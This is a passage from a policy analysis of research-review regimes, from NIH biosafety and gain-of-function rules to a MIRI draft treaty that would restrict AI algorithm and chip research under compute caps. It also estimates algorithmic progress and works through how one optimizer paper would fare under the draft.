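The control list has no general entry for AI algorithms. Unpublished AI code and model weights usually fall into a residual category, so companies can export them without a licence to most places, but not to embargoed countries or blacklisted buyers. No replacement for the 2025 rule on weights appears to have taken effect. Officials could still use existing law to control secret algorithms by adding an entry to the list. Deemed-export rules would then govern which foreign employees a laboratory could tell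 about its methods.

### Is the exemption out of date?

The argument for keeping the exemption rests first on evidence about leaks. The Corson panel found that open research had contributed little to Soviet gains, and Donovan reports few publicized examples since then of significant harm from sharing government-sponsored basic research. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because foreign laboratories have no reason to disclose that an American paper helped them.

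The evidence on cost is firmer. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, estimated that access controls would roughly double the cost of a research programme, adding $1–3 million a year. Restrictions can also drive researchers to a rival. In the 1950s the United States detained and then deported Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on suspicion of communist sympathies. He went on to build China's missile programme.

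Critics answer that the category no longer fits the work it covers. Security officials often pointed out to Donovan that projects labelled basic had obvious military implications, and he agreed. He adds that much research on computing and hypersonic flight doesn't meet the Defense Department's legal definition of basic research, because the researchers have an application in mind. NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research always included applied research, so this is more evidence that agencies use the word "basic" loosely than that they breached the directive. But it weakens the assumption that openly published research is far from practical use.

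A more serious criticism is that classification, the control NSDD-189 relies on, is rarely even considered. Donovan writes that the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health have no officials with the authority to classify new information as secret or top secret, so they have to refer doubtful cases to other agencies. People have told him that such reviews almost never happen. Research at these agencies may stay open because nobody qualified has reviewed it.

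The directive also warned that growing partnerships between government, universities and industry might create "a more significant problem", and companies now pay for most advanced technology development. Restricted Data, secrecy orders and deemed export rules all cover some private work, so Donovan goes too far in concluding that the government cannot classify or otherwise restrict information produced outside federally supported research. But the conclusion is close to true for an AI company's algorithms while they are off the control list.

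Donovan would keep the exemption but give science agencies the power to classify research that poses clearly identified risks, leaving the rest open. He thinks it is incoherent to ask that research be both public and out of China's reach. But university administrators have told him that the Energy Department and other agencies now treat almost all basic research as potentially sensitive, which would bring back the broad grey area that the Corson panel tried to keep small.

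## How does review of dangerous biological research work?

For fifty years, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has required the universities it supports to submit certain experiments to a committee for review, often before the work begins. NIH can require this because it pays for the research, but it cannot itself make new findings secret. Most of the people under review are academic biologists with no connection to weapons.

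### From Asilomar to the biosafety committee

Scientists started this review themselves. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, but biologists were using relatives of bacteria that live in the human gut, and nobody knew whether altered ones could spread outside a laboratory.

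About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide what should follow the moratorium. They agreed that riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and that biologists would leave a few experiments undone.

NIH turned this agreement into its Guidelines in June 1976. The Guidelines defined four levels of laboratory security and banned six kinds of experiment, including cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, cloning genes for potent toxins and releasing recombinant organisms into the environment. Each university had to set up a biosafety committee to check that its projects used the right precautions. A national committee advised NIH on hard cases.

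While the strict rules lasted, they sometimes led researchers to move their work elsewhere. In 1978 a Harvard group trying to clone the human insulin gene took its experiment to a military laboratory in England, because few laboratories met the standard for human DNA. The company Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals, a method the strictest rules did not cover, and succeeded first.

The feared accidents did not happen, and tests suggested that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory. NIH relaxed the precautions in 1978 and exempted many experiments. By 1982 it had replaced the bans with case-by-case approval. The early fears were probably exaggerated. The original rules may have prevented some accidents, but biologists have since done an enormous number of these experiments under looser rules without a known disaster. The Guidelines show that a review regime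 can loosen as evidence comes in. Secrecy orders and Restricted Data have loosened much more slowly.

NIH enforced the Guidelines through its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his funding. Companies without NIH funding faced no such penalty. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the rules to industry, but passed none.

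In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT. In February 1977 it passed an ordinance making the Guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including private labs, which Congress never did nationally. The ordinance made review of general research legally binding, though a biologist could avoid it by moving across the river to Boston. Cambridge still became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

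The Guidelines still apply, as "a term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026), to institutions that receive NIH support and work with recombinant or synthetic DNA. An institution must register its committee with NIH and report significant accidents or violations within thirty days, and some exposures immediately. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the Guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, including unmodified disease agents, and reduces paperwork for low-risk work. The new policy would still bind only institutions with NIH support.

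### The bird flu papers

The Guidelines dealt mainly with accidents. A 2011 dispute raised the question of whether journals should publish results that someone might misuse.

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed between people. Two teams with NIH funding wanted to know whether it could become able to spread easily. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

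In *Marc Lipsitch on Playing Pandemic Roulette in the Lab*, Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist and critic of the work, told Mounk that the researchers hoped to list the features that make a flu virus dangerous so that others could recognize a threatening strain in nature. He feared that such a virus could infect a laboratory worker and spread, that somebody could steal it, or that the findings could help others make one. Withholding a paper addresses only the last of these risks.

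The government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts whose advice was not binding. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The journals delayed publication while officials looked for a way to give the full versions to public health researchers who needed them. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on similar experiments, which they extended to about a year.

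The board reconsidered revised versions of the papers in March 2012 and reversed itself, voting 18 to 0 to publish all of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that his virus was less deadly to ferrets that caught it through the air than early reports had implied, and officials had told the board how the findings might help with monitoring flu in birds. Both papers appeared within three months.

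Officials had also found no practical way to share the withheld details only with people who needed them. The board had in effect asked for a category between secret and open, which NSDD-189 did not provide. Once the details were withheld, sending them to a flu laboratory abroad might also have required an export licence.

Unlike the American board, the Dutch government already had the legal power to require a licence. It told Fouchier that sending his paper to an American journal would count as exporting controlled technology under European Union rules. He applied for the licence under protest and got it in April 2012. His institution then went to court to establish that he had never needed it.

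In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that the exemption for basic scientific research did not apply because the work had a practical aim, and that the methods were too new to count as public knowledge. An appeals court annulled the ruling in July 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the law had required a licence.

For a time, an academic virologist in a democracy needed government permission to submit a paper to a journal. This is a closer precedent for compulsory prepublication review than anything the NSA obtained over cryptography. But officials granted the licence quickly, so the case did not show whether they could have enforced a refusal.

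### Fourteen years of American policy

In March 2012, as the advisory board was reconsidering the papers, the government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern". Federal agencies had to check the work they funded for projects that used one of fifteen listed pathogens or toxins and that scientists expected to produce one of seven kinds of effect, such as making an agent more transmissible or helping it resist treatment. A 2014 policy gave universities the first responsibility for identifying such projects. The lists made the rules easy to apply but left gaps, such as the omission of all coronaviruses.

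In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous. Gain of function means giving an organism a new ability, usually through a genetic change, and most such experiments carry no pandemic risk. The pause affected 21 projects. NIH later exempted 10, including efforts to adapt MERS to mice so that researchers could test vaccines and drugs. The other 11 stayed on hold until December 2017, when a new framework replaced the pause. Under this framework, NIH referred proposals that might create a potential pandemic pathogen to a panel in its parent department, which weighed the risks and benefits before NIH decided on funding.

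A U.S. Government policy of May 2024 combined the two systems. It put dual-use research of concern in one category and research on enhanced pandemic pathogens in another, each with its own review. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) explained to university administrators how NIH would apply the policy, and institutions prepared to comply by May 6, 2025.

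On May 5, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order also told agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries with inadequate oversight and to suspend it in the United States. It called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. The University of Maine warned its researchers that NIH's suspension also applied to unfunded collaborations.

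The suspension began before anyone had settled the permanent rules. Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy, and that NIH still seemed to be funding some risky virology. The replacement policy arrived in July 2026, more than ten months late.

| Policy | What it reached | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 dual-use policies | Federally supported work on 15 agents with 7 kinds of effect | Required a risk review and a plan to reduce the risks |
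| 2014 pause | Gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Stopped new federal funding |
| 2017 framework | Proposals that might create a potential pandemic pathogen | Added a departmental review before funding |
| 2024 policy | Both of the earlier subjects, with more agents | Combined the reviews, but a new order overtook it |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, if the work could cause serious harm to society | Bans federal funding for the most dangerous work and reviews doubtful cases |

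### What is in force in late 2026

On July 20, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all earlier dual-use and gain-of-function policies. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one. The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The government will not fund research that meets this definition. The funding ban also covers "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, which some scientists fear could threaten life on Earth.

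Suppose a university virologist wants a federal grant to study how a virus evades antibodies. She must first state in writing whether the project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might be, she and a committee of at least five experts at her university analyse its risks and benefits before she applies. If the agency is interested in funding the project, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to keep it out of the prohibited category, and a national review body examines both. That body should advise the agency within 90 days, and it may also audit up to a quarter of the statements from researchers who said their projects raised no concern.

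The 2017 panel could support dangerous work if the benefits justified the risks and the laboratory was safe enough, whereas the new review body has to confirm that the work is not dangerous gain-of-function research at all. In principle, the new body only has to classify the work, but under the policy, researchers are also supposed to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and drugs against its possible harm. Two reviewers could therefore agree on the facts of an experiment but disagree on whether the government bans it.

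If the virologist's experiment unexpectedly produces a dangerous result, she must stop and notify her university and the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognize and report it, she and her university can lose their current federal funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. The policy also treats compliance as material to the government's decision to pay, so a university that gives false assurances could face a fraud claim.

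The policy is much less strict about publication. It states that journals "should consider" special procedures for risky papers but doesn't require any. An agency can make limits on sharing information part of the grant, but it decides on them before the experiment rather than after an alarming result.

The ban does not cover purely computational work, including software for designing biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The rules apply to a designed agent if somebody proposes to make it in a laboratory. A White House group will monitor research that combines biology and AI.

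Parts of this system were still unfinished in autumn 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to create the review body and 120 days to issue guidance, though one passage of the policy allows 180 days for the guidance. Projects that NIH flagged under the 2025 order stay paused until both the review body and the guidance are in place.

### Is privately funded research covered?

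The ban applies only to federal money. A university that takes any federal life sciences funding must check all its life sciences research against the definitions and report each year any risky projects funded from other sources. The policy encourages the university to stop dangerous work paid for by a foundation or company but doesn't require it to. An institution with no federal money doesn't have to report, though ignoring the standards may hurt its chances of getting federal money later.

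The policy acknowledges this gap, stating that "additional statutory action is required" to stop such research everywhere in the United States. In a November summary of the policy, Jones Day (2026) still described controls on private work as something an interagency group would explore.

The older Federal Select Agent Program is legally binding on all laboratories, whether or not they have public money. It controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, with criminal penalties for violations. Its regulations also require advance approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as some that would make a listed agent resistant to drugs. This approval requirement closely matches the MIRI draft on three of the four tests, because it covers private researchers (source), applies before the work begins (stage) and is law (force). But its subject is very narrow, and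 it depends on a physical sample that officials can register and inspect.

### How often has review changed anything?

The panel set up in 2017 considered three projects in its first several years, all on influenza, and two of them went ahead. Dozens of laboratories worked on dangerous viruses in that period. The panel may have considered so few projects because few scientists wanted to do the riskiest experiments, or because NIH passed on too few of the proposals it received.

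NIH's handling of a grant to EcoHealth Alliance is evidence of poor referral. The grant supported coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that the project did not need the special review, but told EcoHealth to report promptly if the altered viruses grew much better than the originals. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had not done so, which EcoHealth disputed. In January 2025, years after the experiments, the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

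The 2025 suspension, by contrast, was too broad. It stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Some of the other halted projects studied antibodies and did not work directly with a pathogen. A drug-resistant strain of tuberculosis would still be a serious danger, so reviewers had reason to look at some of this work, but a pause of more than a year is a serious setback for projects that they may clear.

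We can't tell from either record how many accidents or misuses review prevented, because such events are rare and researchers who expect trouble may change a proposal before any reviewer sees it. The record shows that, at least until the ban of 2026, officials asked researchers to make changes, wait or do different experiments far more often than they permanently refused a project.

### Too weak or too chilling?

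Critics who want stricter control object first to who does the reviewing. NIH paid for the H5N1 experiments, and its leaders defended them in public before the papers appeared. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *The Fauci factor*, complains that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand. He adds that the work never helped anyone predict a pandemic, since the next one came from a coronavirus. That is a fair reply to the claim that such work lets scientists stay ahead of nature. But one pandemic is a small sample, and better monitoring of bird flu would have been useful even if H5N1 never spread among people.

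Wain-Hobson judged the 2024 policy weak. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he welcomes its replacement, partly because a definition based on risk can catch experiments that no list anticipated. ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, makes a similar case. Its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, promises "a single, clear standard" in place of several subjective ones and says the policy is not meant to impede basic research.

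Many scientists find the standard unclear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation think the vague wording could complicate the rules. One of them, Lipsitch, told reporters that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

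Nobody has shown that this effect was intended, but it is plausible. A virologist cannot tell in advance how reviewers will interpret "significant negative societal consequences", and a wrong guess could end federal support for her laboratory. Her safest option is to study something else, much as speakers at the 1982 San Diego conference withdrew their papers.

The disagreement about benefits is harder to settle. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the limits could leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks. In August 2026 Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* that scientists need to know how genetic changes make microbes more or less virulent. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, replies that they confuse ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous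 kind, and asks for one example of the dangerous kind producing a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. His distinction is sound, but officials have had trouble applying it. The 2014 pause covered the MERS work in mice, and NIH had to exempt it so that researchers could keep developing treatments.

Alina Chan, a molecular biologist, wants an independent regulator that would also cover private laboratories. *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, in The Defender, which is published by a campaign group hostile to vaccines, quotes her call for a standard "set and enforced by someone other than the researchers doing the work" and their funders. She cites a review that found roughly 300 laboratory infections worldwide between 2000 and 2021, probably an undercount because reporting is voluntary. Most laboratory infections do not spread beyond the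 person infected, so the figure is better evidence that containment fails than that a pandemic is likely.

The independent regulator she proposes would address the conflict of interest at NIH. Independence would not by itself resolve the vagueness, because the regulator would still have to decide which experiments are too dangerous. An American regulator would also have no authority over the growing number of high-security laboratories abroad. Congress has considered a more limited change. The Risky Research Review Act, a Senate bill, would create a separate board to review high-risk proposals, but only those seeking federal funding.

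## What would the proposals for AI and chip research review, and why?

The argument for reviewing AI research starts from a proposed limit on computing power. It is about the combined effect of many papers, whereas reviewers of pathogen research ask what a single experiment might produce.

Developers train an AI model by running a vast number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips, and more operations generally produce a more capable model. Several proposals would therefore cap the number of operations allowed in one training run. But a cap would not stop algorithmic progress, in which researchers keep finding methods that achieve the same capability with fewer operations.

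If the cap is C operations and methods improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at the cap can do what would take C × g<sup>t</sup> operations with today's methods. Scher and colleagues set the cap in their draft at 10<sup>24</sup> operations and take g = 3 from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others. After five years, a run at the cap would therefore match one of about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, 243 times the cap. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The short-lived export rule of 2025 would have required licences for model weights only above 10<sup>26</sup>.

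The same arithmetic affects how much hardware inspectors would have to find. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would have to run continuously for two years to reach the cap. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. At g = 3, it would therefore take roughly three and a half to four and a half years before a single consumer computer could do what the 16 chips can do today. Inspectors can visit data centres, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

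### How fast do methods improve?

The size of g matters a lot because g compounds. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates. One estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the computing power needed to reach a fixed performance in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

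A more recent estimate uses the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a hard science test. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the price fell by an estimated factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. This is an indirect guide, since it measures the cost of using a model rather than training one.

| Yearly factor g | Basis | What a run at the cap is worth after five years |
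|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | Low end of the price-based estimate | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2.7 | Central estimate for pretraining | 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3 | The MIRI draft | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3.22 | Central price-based estimate | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 6.75 | High end of the price-based estimate | 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

Five years of progress would weaken the cap about ninefold at the low end and 14,000-fold at the high end. Other methods of measurement don't narrow the range much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many AI tests on one scale. Its estimates of how much capability rises each year at a given amount of training computation ran from 0.1 to 1.6 units.

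All these figures come from years when companies were free to train ever larger models, and g might fall under a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the benefit of new methods depends heavily on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put the total ten-year gain at 22,000-fold, but the gain may have been only 20-fold for very small runs of about 10<sup>16</sup> operations. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites a breakdown of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, in which only about 2.6-fold, or roughly 9 percent a year, was independent of scale.

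A cap would stop training runs from growing, which would end the part of the measured progress that came from applying good methods to ever larger runs. But 10<sup>24</sup> operations is already a large run, and a new design that works best at large scale could still bring much of its benefit at that size. It would therefore be a mistake to expect g to drop all the way to 1.09.

Progress has also depended on a few discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress* attributes 72 percent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computing, to the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It replaced an older kind of network that read text one item at a time. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. A halt might therefore cover many years in which no major discovery would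 have been made anyway.

The same finding makes a halt more fragile, because one discovery could undo it. Scher and colleagues worry about this separately from the steady trend, citing an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, worth about two years of average progress. Governments would have time to see steady improvement weakening the agreement and respond, but they might have almost no time after a jump of that size. Scher and colleagues also fear that an approach to AI other than today's neural networks could succeed with far less computing power, in which case the cap would hardly matter.

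A halt would probably also lead fewer people to enter the field, and researchers who stayed could not test their ideas in large runs. But people could keep using existing AI systems, and Scher and colleagues warn that a system able to automate AI research could find more efficient methods fast enough to make up for limits on hardware.

The case for reviewing research does not depend on g being 3. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, and even if g were 1.54, methods would improve more than 5,000-fold in twenty years. If g were 1.09, they would improve less than sixfold, and a cap alone might be enough. So the disagreement is about whether progress would nearly stop by itself once large training runs ended. That can't be settled from historical estimates, because nobody has tried ending large training runs.

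### What the MIRI draft restricts

Scher and colleagues published the draft agreement in November 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. Article VIII covers research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and it names four kinds.

The first is better methods for training general-purpose AI. The article restricts an improvement if it would significantly advance a model's capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing power needed to develop such a system.

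The draft also restricts distributed training methods that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, along with methods designed to evade the caps. Developers normally train a large model on thousands of chips in one place, which makes the work visible, but a method that spread the training over many small, distant groups of chips could keep each group below the 16-chip limit.

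The draft also restricts advances in making AI chips because it relies on tracking them, and a simpler way to make them could create a supply that nobody tracked. Tracking is feasible because so few companies can produce the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns.

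Finally, it restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. A more efficient chip needs less electricity for the same work, so a data centre full of them would be easier to hide. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar worry that the gas centrifuge would make a forbidden facility harder to find.

The draft encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, if the work does not advance general capabilities. No approval is needed to train a model with fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The international authority can exempt some larger projects, including self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing. People could keep using existing AI services on monitored chips.

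It is hard to tell in advance whether a paper describes an application or a general method. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, tested it mainly on translation, a specific application. A reviewer applying the draft that year might have let the paper through, even though it contained the largest single advance of the period.

The article's clause on methods mentions only training, but the drafters' commentary states that the prohibition should also cover algorithms used in inference, which means running a model after training. Inference methods can matter because some recent models solve harder problems by doing more computation on each question. The article introduces its four categories as examples, so the reviewing body could probably add inference methods, but a researcher could not tell from the article whether such work was allowed.

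### Who would review it, and what states would owe

The draft creates a Coalition Technical Body, whose Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue under monitoring, and governments would have to make it available to the division for review. Research in the other class, which the November 2025 text calls "prohibited" and an alternative version calls "Banned", would have to stop in all member countries.

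Each member would send a representative to the division, which would answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries lie and could propose moving them. The United States and China, as the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, could each veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the boundaries immediately for thirty days, after which the change would lapse unless the council approved it. Legal research could therefore become illegal within a day. That speed would help in a crisis, but it would make long projects risky for the people who start them.

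The draft would bar member states from assisting or sharing banned research in any way, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The ban on teaching it goes further than American export law, which exempts courses listed in an academic institution's catalogue.

Article IX requires each state to give the following duties to a domestic agency:

- keep in contact with researchers who work close to the restricted areas, and explain the rules to them
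- impose penalties strong enough to deter violations, with new laws where necessary
- provide a secure way to report and contain restricted discoveries that people make by accident

States would also help to verify each other's compliance, for example through interviews with researchers and auditors placed inside some organizations.

The draft leaves the size of the penalties to each state. Its commentary suggests they may need to be severe, and a footnote raises the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity, though the articles themselves do not include this.

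### The broader version published with the book

*Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same structure but much wider categories. *Article IX* on the same site also adds to what governments would monitor.

| Subject | MIRI draft of November 2025 | Version on the book's website |
|---|---|---|
| AI methods | Training methods that significantly raise general capabilities or dramatically cut computing needs | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use |
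| Decentralized training | Methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored sites, or evade the caps | Any decentralized method, and any method designed for consumer hardware |
| AI other than machine learning | Restricted if it would advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification | All of it |
| Chips | Better fabrication and design, within the same general limit | Better fabrication and design, with no such limit |
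| Specific applications | Permitted and encouraged | No exemption in the article |
| Monitoring of researchers | Interviews and employment status | Interviews, employment status and whereabouts |

A paper might make an existing chatbot 5 percent cheaper to run. The book's version would restrict it if the saving came from an improvement to frontier methods, because the paper would make AI more efficient to use. The November 2025 draft probably would not, because the saving is small and does not concern training. The book's version would also restrict a philosopher's work on rule-based reasoning by computer, however modest the project. Under either text, reviewers could place such work in the controlled class instead of banning it, but someone would still have to review it.

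The wider wording has the advantage of covering small improvements, which add up. A test of whether each paper is significant can miss their total effect. Twenty-three improvements of 5 percent each would triple efficiency, which is a year of progress at g = 3. But if *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress* is right that most of the gains came from a few large changes, the narrower test would cover most of the important research and put far fewer researchers under review.

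### One paper, from idea to publication

Suppose a university researcher in a member country has an idea for a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. If it works, it will halve the computation needed to train a general-purpose model. A run at the cap would then achieve what previously took 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At g = 3, this one result would equal about seven and a half months of average progress.

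Today a researcher with an idea for an optimizer that makes training cheaper could develop it and post the paper online without asking anyone. Under the November 2025 draft, she would first need to know whether the idea is restricted. Her country's agency should already have explained the restricted categories to her. The draft's definitions list optimizers among the methods used to create frontier models, but Article VIII restricts a cheaper training method only if the cost reduction is "dramatic", which it doesn't define. She could ask the Research Controls division whether her idea qualifies.

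Neither Article VIII nor Article IX sets up a register of projects, but a state would have to create something like one, because it must ensure that all controlled research is monitored and available for review. A researcher would probably describe her project to the national agency and wait for a classification.

Suppose the division classifies the project as controlled. She can begin, and the training rules let her run tests below 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about a week's work for 16 H100s, without approval. For anything larger, she must submit her code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the computing site. The run may use only techniques on an official whitelist, which doesn't include her optimizer because it is new. She can't show that it works in a larger run unless the technical body adds it, and either the United States or China could block the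 addition.

The draft is less clear about whether she could publish. It forbids sharing banned research but states no such rule for controlled research, so she apparently could. The division might review her results and move the optimizer into the banned class, but the draft sets no waiting period for controlled papers, so she could post hers before the review was finished. National law could require her to wait, as the Dutch government required Fouchier to wait for his export licence.

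If the division bans the project at the start, the researcher is not allowed to do the experiments, even in secret and with no plan to publish. Her government must not fund or host them and must prevent her university from carrying them out. These restrictions are stricter than those in the Atomic Energy Act.

She might also find the optimizer by accident while training a model to read X-rays, which the draft permits. She would then report it through the secure channel, and her country would have to contain the discovery and share the report with the division. The two articles provide no compensation and no formal appeal, though she could ask the division to redraw its categories. Under the book's version, nobody would need to argue about whether halving the training cost is dramatic, because any gain in efficiency would make the research restricted.

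### The precedents in the draft

Scher and colleagues cite historical precedents for their articles. For research restrictions, they cite the American laws and the biologists' agreement covered earlier, along with two operations from the end of the Second World War. The Alsos Mission captured German nuclear scientists and gathered information about their work, and Project Overcast recruited German rocket engineers to work for the United States. For monitoring researchers, they cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work, and the power of international nuclear inspectors to interview the people who run a facility.

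Most of these additional examples concern scientists' jobs and movements rather than the review of their research. The science centre is the most useful one because the agreement would put many AI researchers out of work, and some might sell their skills to a country that had not joined, a problem that penalties alone would not solve.

The draft says that precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". Scher and colleagues base their case for its effectiveness mainly on reasons specific to AI, such as the small number of companies that can make advanced chips.

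That caveat is sound, but some of the examples show less about feasibility than the draft claims. Arms export rules mainly slowed the sale of cryptography products, whereas the draft states that they prevented the private sector from developing and using cryptography broadly until 1996. The draft also omits a closer precedent for Article VIII than those it lists. In the 1960s, four companies stopped their centrifuge research when the Atomic Energy Commission asked them to.

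### Milder options

Governments could accept algorithmic progress and keep lowering the cap. Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty that takes this approach in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It would ban systems that take more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to develop and regulate those above 10<sup>21</sup>. Its definition of "algorithmic improvement" is nearly as broad as the book's restricted category, but it does not put research on such improvements under review. Member states would meet at least once a year to review the cap, and an international agency would later take over adjusting it.

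This would leave the optimizer paper unrestricted but would require wider controls on computing. To offset progress at g = 3, governments would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations after five years. By the MIRI draft's figures, 16 H100s could perform that many operations in three days. Before long the treaty would have to regulate small laboratories and then ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues want to avoid by restricting research. Miotti's approach is more attractive if g falls sharply under a halt, or if the halt needs to last only a few years.

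Another option is to classify AI methods for national advantage. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Classifying the companies' methods would go further. A company could still use an optimizer, for example, but the government would forbid it to tell outsiders how the optimizer works.

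Nuclear secrecy is a much better precedent for this policy than for a ban, because it let approved people continue the research. But classification would not preserve a cap, because progress could continue inside the approved laboratories even if it slowed abroad. Scher and colleagues reject racing ahead while slowing opponents as an alternative to their plan, because they expect superintelligence to be catastrophic whichever country builds it.

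The mildest option leaves the decision to the developers. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generated text, but held back the full version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November. OpenAI published a paper explaining the approach with the February announcement, so its review applied more to releasing a product than to publishing research.

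By late 2026, companies were also withholding research findings. In a joint statement that December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings, did not publish their methods and consulted the American government on what to disclose and when. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reported a warning that a major breakthrough could "melt the internet".

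These companies had a strong reason to hold back because they depend on the same encryption as everyone else. By contrast, a company that kept a better optimizer secret would gain an advantage over competitors and would presumably use it. Voluntary publication review could therefore slow the spread of such a method, but it would give the company no reason to stop looking for the next one.

### What governments had done by December 2026

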